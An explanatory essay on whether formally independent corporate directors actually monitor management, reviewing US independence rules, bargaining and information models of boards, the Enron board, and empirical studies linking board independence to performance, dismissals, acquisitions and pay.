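# Do Formally Independent Directors Monitor Management? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Safety Committees

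## What makes a director independent on paper, and how monitoring is measured

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company and its managers. In the United States, company law and stock-exchange rules rely heavily on independent directors, who have no job at the company and no significant dealings with it. Lawmakers expect them to restrain executives whose interests differ from those of the shareholders. Researchers in finance, accounting and law have been testing that expectation since the 1980s. It now matters to AI developers too, because some have given committees of outside directors oversight of safety decisions, such as whether to release a new model.

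### Monitoring and advising

A board hires the chief executive and sets their pay, approves large transactions and oversees the accounts. Most of this work is either advising or monitoring. Advising means sharing knowledge and contacts with management. Monitoring means checking what management does and acting on the findings, for example by dismissing the chief executive, limiting pay or refusing a project.

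Employees who sit on the board, such as a finance director, are awkwardly placed to monitor the chief executive because they report to the chief executive and depend on them for promotion. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, adds that insiders tend to overrate the company's own plans, while independent directors care more about how people outside the company judge them. Independent directors know less about the business, however, since they see it only a few days a year. Gordon argues that this handicap shrank as disclosure rules tightened and share prices came to reflect more information, so that a director could judge management from public signals.

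Around 1950, the board of a large American company typically consisted of its own senior officers, some outsiders with close business links to the company, such as its banker or lawyer, and a few nominally independent people chosen by the chief executive. Gordon combined surveys from the following decades and estimated that the share of independent directors rose from roughly 20% in 1950 to 75% in 2005. The 1950 figure is uncertain because no survey before 1970 separated outsiders with links to the company from those without. Gordon applied the 1970 split to earlier boards, which probably overstates their independence. The term "independent director" came into use only in the 1970s, after a run of business failures and bribery scandals.

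Growth has since slowed, mostly because little room remains. Hasan and Miah (2025), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, cite figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart that put the average share of independent directors at 84% in 2011 and 86% in 2021. Mishra, in *Proxy Season 2026*, reports that independence has risen over time in both the S&P 500 and the broader Russell 3000, and expects further gains to be limited because chief executives so commonly sit on the board. On a board of ten, the chief executive's seat alone caps the share at 90%.

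### The bright-line test

Much of the present system dates from 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act requires a listed company's audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor) to consist entirely of independent directors. The two main exchanges, the NYSE and Nasdaq, went further in their 2002–2003 listing rules. According to *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008), most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on the committees that set executive pay and nominate new directors. The audit committee must have at least three members, all financially literate. Nasdaq allows some flexibility over the pay and nominating committees, and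 companies with a controlling shareholder are exempt from some of these rules.

The exchanges define independence for these rules with a bright-line test, a checklist of ties that disqualify a director. Under the NYSE version, a director fails if he or she worked for the company within the last three years or received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it, apart from director's fees, in any twelve months of that period. The board must also find that the director has no "material relationship" with the company. S&P Global's *Director Independence* shows the usual outcome. The financial-data company's board found that everyone who served on it during 2024 was independent except the current chief executive and her predecessor.

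The test sorts directors into three groups. Inside directors are employees. Grey directors (Gordon calls them "affiliated") are not employees but fail the test because they have a business, family or past employment tie to the company or its management. The company's regular outside lawyer would be a grey director. Everyone else is formally independent.

A checklist is easy to apply, and a shareholder can verify much of it from public filings. But it covers only the listed ties, and only above the threshold. The pay criterion disqualifies a director who received $121,000 in consulting fees but not one who received $119,000. The checklist omits friendship with the chief executive, membership of the same club and the date of appointment. The date matters because a director who joined under the sitting chief executive (a "co-opted" director, in the research literature) may owe the seat to the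 person he or she is supposed to watch. The checklist also doesn't assess whether a director has the time, knowledge or temperament to object.

### The yardsticks

Researchers can rarely watch directors at work, so they look for traces that monitoring ought to leave. Each trace has other possible causes.

Turnover-performance sensitivity is how much the chance that a chief executive is dismissed rises when the company does badly. In its simplest form a researcher estimates

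chance of dismissal = a + b × performance + c × independence + d × (performance × independence)

and looks mainly at d. If b is negative (good results protect the chief executive) and d is negative too, then poor results cost chief executives their jobs more often where boards are more independent. This yardstick comes close to the heart of monitoring, because dismissal is the board's own decision. It still has blind spots. Companies often present a dismissal as a retirement, so the researcher has to guess which departures were forced. A board may also fire someone for bad luck, which is poor monitoring, or correct a chief executive so early that it never needs to fire anyone.

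Researchers use two measures of monitoring based on the chief executive's pay. The first is the level of pay, which may show that a board gives in too easily. Large and complicated companies pay more anyway, so researchers look for pay above what size, industry and results would predict. The second is pay-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chief executive's wealth changes when the share price changes. High sensitivity can mean that directors bargained hard for shareholders, or equally that they granted many stock options and relied on those incentives instead of supervising the executive themselves.

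Researchers usually measure how well a board monitors acquisitions by how the buyer's share price moves, relative to the market, in the few days around the announcement. A fall suggests that investors think the company is overpaying and that the board let it happen. This measure leaves out the deals that the board talked management out of, which may include its most effective monitoring.

Restatements, which are formal corrections of accounts a company has already published, relate most directly to the audit committee's work. A restatement shows that an earlier check failed. But only errors that somebody finds lead to restatements, and a newly vigilant committee may find more of them, so better monitoring can increase restatements for a year or two.

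Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value, is the least direct measure of what directors do. A q of 1.5 means that investors value the assets at 50% more than their book value. Products, growth prospects and interest rates all affect it. A company with a valuable patent can have a high q despite an inattentive board, while a board that dismisses a failing chief executive may still have a low q because its industry is dying. A study that finds no link between independence and q therefore has not shown that independent directors fail to monitor. Gordon adds that if independent boards pushed the whole economy towards serving shareholders, companies with fewer independent directors would have changed as well, so a comparison between companies would miss most of the gain.

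### Why a correlation can mislead

Even with a good measure of monitoring, endogeneity remains a problem because companies choose their boards partly in response to performance and to who holds power.

Poor results can lead a company to appoint more independent directors, which can make independence look harmful when companies are compared at a single point in time. In an invented example, Alder makes cameras for a shrinking market. After two bad years, its shareholders pressed it to raise its share of independent directors from 40% to 80%. Its q was 1.1 before the change and 1.0 after it. Birch, an invented software company, has 40% independent directors and a q of 1.6. Alder now has twice Birch's share of independent directors and a q lower by 0.6, but its poor results came before the change and prompted it. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*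 (Bhagat and Black, 1998) found that large American companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent.

One remedy is a regression with firm fixed effects, which compares each company only with itself at other times. This removes the effect of everything permanent about Alder, such as its line of business, and the apparent harm shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. Other things that changed for Alder over the same years can still affect the estimate. The camera market kept shrinking, and that alone could account for the remaining 0.1. The method also needs boards that change, which is a problem when the average independent share moves by only two percentage points in a decade.

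Difference-in-differences uses a change imposed from outside the company. Suppose an exchange now requires every company to have an independent majority. Birch must appoint new directors, while Alder already complies. Over the next two years, a recession lowers Alder's q from 1.0 to 0.8 and Birch's from 1.6 to 1.5. Birch lost 0.1 and Alder lost 0.2, so the estimated effect of the new directors is a gain of 0.1. This assumes that Birch's q would have fallen as much as Alder's without the rule. If software would have weathered the recession better than cameras anyway, the 0.1 can't be credited to the new directors. The 2002–2003 listing rules made this kind of comparison possible because, as Linck and colleagues report, the companies with the least independent boards changed the most.

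### Enron's board

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Gordon (2002), in *What Enron Means for the Management and Control of the Modern Business*, called its board "splendid" on paper, with only two insiders among its fourteen members. The other 86% were outsiders, the same as the average share of independent directors at large companies twenty years later. A former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school chaired the audit committee. The directors also had money at stake, with the median director holding about $1.8 million in Enron stock at the end of 2000, according to *Characteristics of a Rubber Stamp Board* (Ackert, Khayati and Tompkins, 2023).

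Enron's board nevertheless approved the arrangements that contributed to the company's collapse. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the audit committee heard in February 1999 that Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. The full board voted three times in 1999 and 2000 to let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up private funds that did business with Enron, which put him on both sides of the deals. The main safeguard for the second fund was a review of each transaction by two executives of Fastow's rank. The directors did not routinely meet without management and could recall only two instances of dissenting votes over many years.

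Ackert and colleagues found in Enron's minutes from 1997 to 2001 that 99.5% of votes by the board and its executive committee passed unanimously, with no change to management's proposal. Unanimity alone proves little, since boards usually settle their disagreements before a vote, and the same minutes show directors routinely questioning management. So the researchers also put a version of the Fastow proposal to 94 business students, and 84% declined to approve it. The comparison somewhat favors the students, because their version included no safeguards and they weren't deciding alongside respected colleagues.

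Several of the usual measures would not have revealed the problem at Enron. Its shares still traded at around $80 in early 2001, which implies a high q. The company did not restate its accounts until that November, when it cut $586 million from profits reported since 1997. Executive pay moved closely with the share price, but Gordon (2003), in *Governance Failures of the Enron Board and the New Information Order*, points out that the board approved this pay scheme while it was unwilling to monitor results and financial controls closely. The clearest warning was the level of pay. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, received more than $140 million in 2000, about ten times the average at large public companies.

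The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found financial ties between Enron and most of its twelve outside directors. In 2000 Enron paid one of them, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting, far above today's $120,000 limit. It paid another, John Wakeham, $72,000, which is under the limit, but he sat on the audit committee, and Sarbanes-Oxley now bars members of that committee from taking consulting fees. Enron and Lay also gave nearly $600,000 over five years to a cancer centre that two of the directors had led at different times. The pay limit would not cover these gifts because they did not go to the directors themselves. Gordon argues in a 2002 essay that such side benefits are more harmful than they look, because management can withdraw a donation or a contract without anyone noticing, whereas dropping a director from the board invites questions.

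The subcommittee concluded that the exchanges should tighten their requirements, and they did. But Gordon also blamed long service, familiarity and a boardroom culture that discouraged suspicion, which limits on consulting fees do not address. Deakin and Konzelmann (2003) reject the view that monitoring failed. They argue that the directors underestimated the risks in Enron's business plan and never set up an effective system of internal control, though noticing such risks is arguably a large part of monitoring. We cannot observe how Enron would have fared if its directors had had no ties to it, so choosing between these explanations requires evidence from many other companies and some account of why a director with nothing to lose might still keep quiet.

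## Theory: why a director who passes the test might not monitor

Monitoring takes a director's time and strains relations with the chief executive, while most of the gain goes to shareholders. A bright-line independence test removes some of a director's reasons for sparing the chief executive, but it leaves these in place. Economists have modeled the consequences, including who ends up on the board and what the chief executive chooses to tell directors.

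### Bargaining over the board

In the model in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998), directors dislike monitoring, and the more a director dislikes it, the less independent he or she is. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) quotes the article as saying that this shows in "the way he or she behaves". Independence in the model is therefore a matter of conduct, so a director with none of the ties on the exchanges' checklist can still have very little of it.

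Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, set out the order of events:

1. The company does well or badly under its chief executive, and the directors revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability.
2. They either hire a replacement or keep the chief executive and bargain over salary and the make-up of the board.
3. The board decides whether to pay for further evidence about the chief executive's ability. The more independent it is, the more likely it is to do so.
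4. If the evidence is bad enough, the board replaces the chief executive. Profits then depend on the ability of whoever is in charge.

By the third step the chief executive already has the job, so further evidence about their ability can only put it at risk. They therefore want directors who won't look for that evidence. Their power to get such directors depends on how able the board thinks they are compared with possible successors. After several good years the board would lose a lot if they left, so it has to offer them something to stay.

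The board could offer a pay rise instead, but it loses less by making a small concession on independence. Suppose the directors have settled on the level of independence that suits them best. A small move of size d away from that level causes them a loss proportional to d², because the slope is zero at the top of a curve, whereas a pay rise of size d costs them the full d. If the loss is exactly d², a concession of 0.1 loses them 0.01 on independence and 0.1 on salary. The board therefore gives up some of each, but concedes more readily on independence. If the two sides bargain again a few years later, the newer, friendlier directors prefer a lower level of independence, and they again lose little by taking a small step down from it.

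This gives the model's best-known prediction, that a board becomes less independent over a successful chief executive's tenure. Poor results bring the chief executive's perceived ability down towards that of a replacement, which removes the chief executive's bargaining power. A newly hired replacement has none either, because many others could do the job. The directors can then fill vacancies with people who will monitor, so the model also predicts that outsiders tend to join after bad years. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, considered the evidence for both predictions strong.

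Longer records make the erosion look much less important. Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, studied more than 16,000 chief executives of American listed companies from 1918 to 2011. Independence did rise when a new chief executive arrived and then fell, faster after good results. But the average fall was 0.14 percentage points a year, so a board of ten would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. They found no fall after the 2002–2003 listing rules.

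However, their measure may miss much of what the model describes. They counted a director as independent if he or she had never been an officer of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname, so replacing a demanding outsider with an agreeable one does not change the count. Graham and colleagues also found that after the new rules, longer-serving chief executives became more likely to take the title of board chair as well. This fits the 1998 article's warning that reforms will change little if they do not affect the bargaining itself.

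Legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue instead that chief executives get friendly boards because they control nominations, whether or not they are unusually able. If power reflects rare ability, share prices should do worse when a powerful chief executive dies suddenly than when a less powerful one does. Graham and colleagues found that prices did about 3% better when the chief executive who died was long-serving, a founder or also the board chair. That favors Bebchuk and Fried's account, although a founder's death can also raise hopes of a takeover, which would lift the share price whatever the board had been doing.

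### Keeping a tough board in the dark

A chief executive can also weaken a board without changing its members, by telling it less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) starts from the board's double role as adviser and monitor. In its model, a company must choose one project. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth considering. The directors have the expertise to find the best project in that group, but they often don't know which group to study unless the chief executive tells them. The chief executive's preferred project differs somewhat from the one shareholders would want.

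Telling the directors improves their advice, which the chief executive welcomes. It also makes them more willing to impose their own choice, and the chief executive dislikes losing control. So the chief executive shares the information only if

gain from better advice ≥ rise in the chance of being overruled × net cost of being overruled

Sharing information with the board raises the chief executive's chance of being overruled in proportion to the board's independence, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily directors can oppose the chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better advice gained by sharing is worth 3 to the chief executive, that being overruled is a loss of 10, and that sharing raises the chance of being overruled by 0.6 times the board's independence. If independence is 0.4, the expected loss from sharing is 2.4, so the chief executive shares. If independence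 is 1, the expected loss is 6, so the chief executive withholds the information. The chief executive switches from sharing to withholding when independence passes 0.5.

Which board is best for shareholders then depends on how much the chief executive values control:

- If control matters little to the chief executive, shareholders can have a fully independent board and a candid chief executive.
- If it matters more, they do better with a board at the threshold, accepting less monitoring in return for information.
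- If it matters a great deal, candor costs too much, and they should choose a fully independent board that works with whatever it can find out for itself. This works only if directors have a reasonable chance of learning the facts without the chief executive.

Adams and colleagues describe a different argument for weak boards, made by Almazan and Suarez. Once a chief executive has done the hard work, a strong board can push down their pay by threatening dismissal. A chief executive who expects this works less hard.

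Adams and Ferreira assume that shareholders choose the board, but they concede that shareholders may have little control over it. This matters because a board that shareholders made friendly to encourage candor looks much the same from outside as one that the chief executive has packed. They also assume that directors can't punish a chief executive for withholding information, since part-time directors may not know what they should have been told. The case for a friendly board is weaker where directors can get information without relying on the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira say that more independence will not improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

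The case weakens further where someone other than the monitors advises the chief executive. Some European countries have a two-tier system, with a management board that advises the chief executive and a separate supervisory board that monitors. Adams and Ferreira find that the supervisory board should always be fully independent, because the chief executive can confide in the advisers without giving the monitors information to use against management. They suggest that an American audit committee resembles a supervisory board in this respect, so it too should be fully independent.

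### Gratitude, deference and reputation

Both models assume that directors are worse off if they oppose management, but neither explains much about why. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) collects explanations from psychology and sociology. One is gratitude. Chief executives tend to earn more when they sat on the committee that nominated the directors, which suggests that the directors feel indebted to them. Another is that people interpret a friend's actions charitably. A director who likes the chief executive may sincerely see a bad quarter as bad luck, and so may never face a choice between loyalty and duty.

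A Delaware court took this seriously in 2003, in a lawsuit by shareholders against directors of the software company Oracle. Oracle had asked a committee of two Stanford professors to decide whether the suit should go ahead. The defendants included another Stanford professor who had taught one of the two, a major donor to the university, and Oracle's chief executive, who had given Stanford millions and was considering giving more. The judge doubted the committee's impartiality and refused its request to dismiss the case. Tung points out that the two professors could still have counted as independent under the NYSE's rules, which do not list gifts to a charity as a disqualifying tie.

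Directors may also want to keep their seats. Coles and colleagues note that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, and that shareholders nearly always elect everyone on it. They expect co-opted directors to dislike monitoring more than other directors do.

A director's reputation outside the company could outweigh all this. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in the 1980s that outside directors want other companies to know them as expert monitors. Hermalin and Weisbach reply that a reputation for not making trouble can be valuable too. Which reputation helps a director more presumably depends on who fills the next seat, since large shareholders with a say would favour a vigilant director and chief executives an agreeable one. Even a director who wants to look vigilant has most reason to act where people can see it, for example by calling for a dismissal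 after a public scandal. Questioning an obscure accounting choice may earn no credit.

### A toy example with five votes

A toy example shows how these costs combine with what directors know. A board of five must vote on a project that the chief executive wants, and three votes against will block it. All five directors pass the bright-line test. Blocking a bad project is worth 10 to each director, and blocking a good one loses each of them 5. If a director thinks the chance that the project is bad is p, the expected benefit of blocking it is

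10p − 5(1 − p)

A director votes against only if this exceeds what they would personally lose by opposing the chief executive. That loss is 2 for a director who joined before the chief executive took office and 6 for a co-opted director. For now, each director votes as if their vote will decide the matter.

| What directors have seen | Chance the project is bad | Expected benefit of blocking | Votes against with two co-opted directors | Votes against with three co-opted directors |
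|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management's summary | 30% | −0.5 | 0 (approved) | 0 (approved) |
| Part of the analysis | 60% | 4 | 3 (blocked) | 2 (approved) |
| The full analysis | 80% | 7 | 5 (blocked) | 5 (blocked) |

The board is formally 100% independent in every row. Co-option changes the outcome only in the middle row, where directors have grounds for doubt but no proof and a single seat decides the vote. Directors who have seen only the summary approve the project even if they are willing to oppose the chief executive, and those who have seen the full analysis block it even if most of them owe their seats to the chief executive.

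The table is also consistent with Adams and Ferreira's result. Suppose the chief executive fears the board with two co-opted directors and shows it only the summary, but consults the friendlier board early and shares the full analysis. The tougher board then approves the bad project 5–0, while the friendlier one blocks it 5–0.

In reality a director can't be sure of casting the deciding vote. On the board with two co-opted directors in the middle row, each of the other three would lose 2 by opposing the project and would gain 4 only if both of the others opposed it too. A director who puts the chance of that at 40% expects a gain of 1.6, which is less than 2, and votes yes. If all three reason this way, the project passes unanimously even though a majority would have preferred to block it. Opposing is riskier in a 1998 model by Vincent Warther that Adams and colleagues describe, where a director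 who criticizes management and turns out to be in the minority may lose the seat. Meeting without management would help, because the three could find out that they agree, but Enron's directors did not routinely hold such meetings.

### Where the accounts disagree

The raw correlation between independence and company performance can't distinguish between these accounts. In the bargaining model, success produces friendlier boards, so independence is endogenous because it depends on performance. In Adams and Ferreira's model, each company has the board that suits it, and forcing a company with a friendly board to copy one with a tough board could make it worse off.

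The theories differ more over when boards change. The bargaining account implies that independence falls specifically after success, while Bebchuk and Fried's account implies that it can fall under any chief executive who keeps control of nominations. If advice matters most, a board should change as the chief executive's need for advice changes. Graham and colleagues found one such pattern in companies that hired a chief executive from outside, where independence fell at first and rose later. They attribute this to the newcomer's need for insiders' knowledge.

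The date of a director's appointment provides another test. If gratitude or bargaining matters, directors who joined under the sitting chief executive should be less likely to dismiss that executive after poor results, even when they are formally independent. If directors care mainly about a reputation for vigilance, the date should make no difference. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a friendly board may also dismiss fewer chief executives, but the company may gain from better-informed decisions, so a low dismissal rate alone can't show that shareholders are worse off.

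The theories differ most on what happens when a rule forces companies to appoint more independent directors. If directors want to be known as good monitors, monitoring should improve almost everywhere. If bargaining with the chief executive determines how much directors monitor, little should change, because the chief executive will find agreeable people who pass the test or win concessions elsewhere. Adams and Ferreira's model implies that the effect depends on how easily outsiders can learn about the business. Tung cites a study by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas that found this pattern, with gains where information was easy to get and losses where it was hard to get.

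## Studies of independence ratios and company performance

Most research on independent directors compares their share of the board with the company's profits or market value. Hermalin and Weisbach noted in 2003 that such comparisons outnumbered studies of what boards do. The link between board independence and performance is usually weak or absent, and whether it is positive or negative depends on the method and the years studied.

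### Bhagat and Black's long-horizon study

Bhagat and Black measured board independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, so a grey director counts as halfway between the two. A board of ten with seven independent directors, two insiders and one grey director scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Replacing the grey director with an independent one raises the score to 0.6, while replacing an insider with an independent director raises it to 0.7.

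Bhagat and Black studied 934 of the largest American companies, using data on their boards in early 1991 and their performance from 1985 to 1995. The long period allows for appointments that take years to affect profits. For 205 of the companies, chosen at random, they also had board data from early 1988. Companies with more independent boards did no better on accounting profits, Tobin's q or long-run share returns.

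The researchers found no evidence that unprofitable companies gained by adding independent directors. But companies tend to add them after bad years, which could hide a real benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising a board from 60% to 80% independent adds 1 percentage point to a company's return on assets (its yearly profit as a percentage of its assets). Strong companies earn 10% and leave their boards at 60%. Weak companies earn 9%, move to 80% and then earn 10%. A researcher who compares the two groups afterwards would find identical returns and wrongly conclude that independence makes no difference. If the weak companies had started at 6%, they would have reached only 7%, and independence would seem to lower returns by 3 percentage points.

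Bhagat and Black tried to correct for this by estimating both directions of influence together, using past performance to help separate them. They still found no link. The correction is doubtful, though, if past performance helps determine who sits on the board, as it does in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model.

### How the method changes the answer

Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, took on that problem directly. They assembled data on about 6,000 American companies of all sizes from 1991 to 2003, at two-year intervals. On average, 54% of the companies changed their level of independence within any two years, which gave the researchers plenty of movement to study. They then estimated the link with return on assets in four ways:

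| Method | Removes permanent differences between companies | Accounts for past performance | Change in return on assets for 10 percentage points more outside directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | No | No | −0.27 percentage points (significant) |
| Fixed effects | Yes | No | +0.20 percentage points (significant) |
| Ordinary regression with past performance | No | Yes | +0.06 percentage points (not significant) |
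| Dynamic panel estimator | Yes | Yes | −0.11 percentage points (not significant) |

The negative result in the first row may arise because able chief executives both earn high profits and bargain for friendlier boards.

The flaw in the positive result in the second row is harder to spot, because fixed effects are supposed to deal with such differences. Suppose two companies, Cedar and Elm, have boards that don't affect profits. Each earns an average of 10% over two periods and starts with a board that is 65% independent. In the first period Cedar is lucky and earns 12%, while Elm earns 8%. Cedar's chief executive uses the good result to get a board that is only 60% independent, and Elm's shareholders push theirs up to 70%. Then the luck reverses, and Cedar earns 8% and Elm 12%. A researcher who compares each company with itself finds that profits and independence both fell at Cedar and both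 rose at Elm. The boards seem to have caused the changes in profits, which were really due to luck.

The dynamic panel estimator tries to avoid both errors. In outline, it works like this:

1. It includes the company's profits from two and four years earlier, so that the board doesn't get credit for the effects of an earlier good or bad spell.
2. It looks at changes within each company, which cancels out anything permanent about it.
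3. It uses the company's board and accounts from six and eight years earlier to predict recent changes in the board, and relates only the predicted part to profits. The older figures can't be a response to this year's luck.

The method assumes that nothing else that varies over time affects both the board and profits, but a new chief executive might well affect both. Wintoki and colleagues tested the standard statistical checks on simulated data. With 1,000 companies, the checks failed to detect a bias of up to about 12% at least nine times in ten.

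They report no causal relation between board structure and performance, but "no detectable relation" would be safer because the estimate in the last row is very imprecise. Given its standard error, 10 percentage points more outside directors could plausibly lower return on assets by about 1.6 percentage points or raise it by about 1.4. Both of the significant results in the table fall well within that range. They also counted every non-executive director as an outsider, so grey directors raise the ratio as much as formally independent ones do.

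### A reversal after 2002

Wintoki and colleagues' data end just as the new listing rules arrive. In *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) studied 1998 to 2007 and found that greater board independence was associated with lower return on assets before 2002 and higher return on assets afterwards. According to their 2010 working paper, the sample contained 1,000 to 1,400 large companies a year, and the average share of independent directors rose from 61.6% to 72.0% between the two periods.

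One possible reason is that the reforms made independent directors more active, for example by requiring them to meet regularly as a group. The positive link after 2002 came from companies that had added independent directors since the previous year, while the others showed no significant link. Bhagat and Bolton acknowledge that other events at the time, such as corporate scandals and greater shareholder activism, could have produced the same pattern.

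Companies might also have become looser about whom they called independent. Bhagat and Bolton checked this in 2013 by separately analyzing companies that had reclassified a director between grey and independent and companies that had not. The reversal appeared in both groups. But when they pooled the data from 2000 to 2005, they found no link, as Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas had for the same years.

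There are two reasons to be cautious about the reversal. To deal with endogeneity, Bhagat and Bolton used instruments, which are variables that should be related to board independence but have no separate connection with profits. One of these was the average percentage of the company's stock that its directors owned. Yet their own main finding is that companies earn more when the median director holds more stock, measured in dollars, so directors' shareholdings probably have a separate connection with profits. They concede that instruments free of this problem are "close to impossible" to find. (Stock is no guarantee of vigilance either. The median director in their sample held about $887,000, roughly half of what Enron's median director held.)

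The other reason is that they found no consistent link between independence and share returns or q in either period. They say this is what one would expect in an efficient market. That makes sense for returns, since the share price will already reflect a board that investors know is good. But the higher share price should also raise q. If independent directors were making companies lastingly more profitable after 2002, investors do not seem to have valued it.

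### Combining the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which reduces the role of chance. *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* (Solarino and Boyd, 2022) lists the earlier meta-analyses on boards. Their pooled correlations between the share of outside directors and company performance range from −0.02 to 0.08. Even at 0.08, the share of outside directors would account for less than 1% of the variation in performance.

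Recent meta-analyses have not settled whether board independence improves company performance. *Corporate boards and firm performance* (Prashar and Gupta, 2021) combined 148 studies from 31 countries and found a significant positive effect of independence. *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2022; final version 2026) combined 139 studies and found no significant direct relationship between board characteristics and financial performance. These results may differ less than they seem to, because with 50,000 observations a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant but too small to matter much to a shareholder.

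Solarino and Boyd reviewed 86 articles on 40 countries and found that the link is stronger where family, religion and community matter more. These differences explain more than differences in law do. Combining studies doesn't remove endogeneity, however. If failing companies everywhere add independent directors, pooling a hundred simple correlations gives a precise estimate that still doesn't measure the effect of independence on performance.

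### Dismissals, acquisitions and pay

A board affects profits only through what it does, and Hermalin and Weisbach argue that the effect of occasional meetings is easily lost among everything else that moves profits. Some invented numbers show how easily. Suppose that 10% of companies have a failing chief executive in a given year, that independent boards are 20 percentage points more likely than others to dismiss one, and that a dismissal raises return on assets by 3 percentage points. The average difference in return on assets between companies with independent boards and the rest is then

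0.10 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.06 percentage points

If return on assets varies between companies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a researcher would need more than 200,000 companies of each kind to detect that difference reliably. Wintoki and colleagues had about 20,000 observations. A large difference in how boards treat failing chief executives could therefore have too small an effect on profits for a study of this size to detect.

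In 1988, Weisbach compared how closely CEO departures followed poor performance at companies with outsider-dominated and insider-dominated boards. According to Hermalin and Weisbach's survey, the link was stronger where outsiders dominated, whether he measured performance by share returns or accounting profits. Where insiders dominated, departures had no evident connection with performance.

Hermalin and Weisbach doubt that insiders were acting on information that outsiders lacked. Such information would tend to show up in results eventually, so CEO departures at companies with insider-dominated boards would follow performance at least loosely. Outsider-dominated boards are also more likely to choose a successor from outside the company, which fits the idea that they are less attached to the existing management.

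Bhagat and Bolton repeated the test on 1,951 changes of chief executive between 1998 and 2007. Using press reports, they classed a departure as disciplinary if the chief executive was fired, left "to pursue other interests" or went without a stated reason. They excluded chief executives who died, were over 63, left under an announced plan or stayed on as chair for more than a year. After poor share returns, disciplinary departures were more likely at companies with more independent boards. This held both before and after the 2002 reforms, although the link between board independence and profits changed sign. That change is therefore hard to explain by independent boards having been lax about failing chief executives before the reforms.

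Evidence on acquisitions supports the same conclusion. Hermalin and Weisbach's survey describes a 1992 study by Byrd and Hickman, which found that buyers' share prices fell by 0.07% over the two days around a bid when at least half the directors were independent, and by 1.86% when fewer were. In another study in the survey, shareholders of companies that received takeover offers earned about 20 percentage points more when outside directors held a majority of the seats. Companies with less independent boards may differ in other ways, such as having chief executives who like to expand, so the directors may not account for the whole gap.

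A newer study by Bonnie Buchanan, Shuhui Wang and Tina Yang examined chief executives' "inside debt", meaning pensions and deferred pay, at 942 American companies from 2006 to 2019. Too much inside debt can make an executive overly cautious, because it ties their wealth to the company's long-term financial health. The researchers calculated a suitable level for each company from its size, debts, growth prospects and other traits, and measured how fast the board moved inside debt toward that level. If the suitable level were $10 million and the actual level $6 million, a board that closed half the gap in a year would reach $8 million, while one that closed a quarter would reach $7 million.

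The University of Surrey's *Firms with independent board members are more willing to challenge risky CEO pay structures* (2026) reports that boards with more independent directors closed the gap to the calculated level faster. The difference was largest at fast-growing companies, at those with easy access to finance and under overconfident chief executives. This is evidence that independent directors do more than approve whatever pay package they receive, but it depends heavily on what the calculated level reflects. If it mainly reflects what similar companies pay, quick adjustment could mean that a board follows common practice, which a chief executive may not mind.

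### Why the link with performance is weak

One explanation is that independence has no effect. The findings on dismissals and acquisitions are evidence against this, but they are also correlations. Hermalin and Weisbach suspect that some boards are independent-minded for other reasons, and that these boards both recruit outsiders and monitor well. If so, adding directors who pass the bright-line test to a board that the chief executive dominates would raise the ratio but do little to improve monitoring.

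Another possibility is that companies already have the boards that suit them. A software company might do best with 60% independent directors and a bank with 85%, and if each already has the share that suits it, comparing them will show no benefit from independence. Share prices rose by an average of 0.2% when companies announced new outside directors, which may mean that the companies had too few. But in some tests prices also rose when an insider joined, so investors may just expect companies to change their boards for good reasons. Bowen and Taillard offer more direct evidence that boards already suited their companies. They found evidence that companies became less efficient if the 2002–2003 rules forced them to replace directors. But chief executives often have a say in choosing the board, and what suits them may not suit the company.

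The drawbacks of independence might also offset its benefits. Better monitoring could come with worse advice if chief executives tell independent boards less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* also raises the possibility that independent directors who spend more time in committees without managers have fewer chances to question them. Bhagat and Bolton's 2013 appendix fits this account. Independence went with better performance where information was easy to obtain, and companies that spent heavily on research did better with fewer independent directors.

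A straight-line comparison would also miss the effect of independent directors if their drawbacks grew with the ratio. If companies earn 5% with 20% independent directors, 8% with 50% and 5% with 80%, the best-fitting straight line is flat even though the board matters a good deal. Piosik (2025) found a curve of this shape among 5,183 young Danish companies. The curve is hard to reconcile with the view that every company already has a suitable board, because companies at either end could apparently do better by moving towards the middle. Start-ups may differ from large listed companies, where investors and regulators have had longer to shape the board.

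Finally, formal independence may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that one board of ten has six formally independent directors and another has eight, but only half of those on each board would oppose the chief executive when it mattered. The second board then has just one more director who would object. If the chief executive picked the two extra people for their agreeableness, both boards have three who would object, and a study of the ratio would find no effect even if such directors do a great deal of good.

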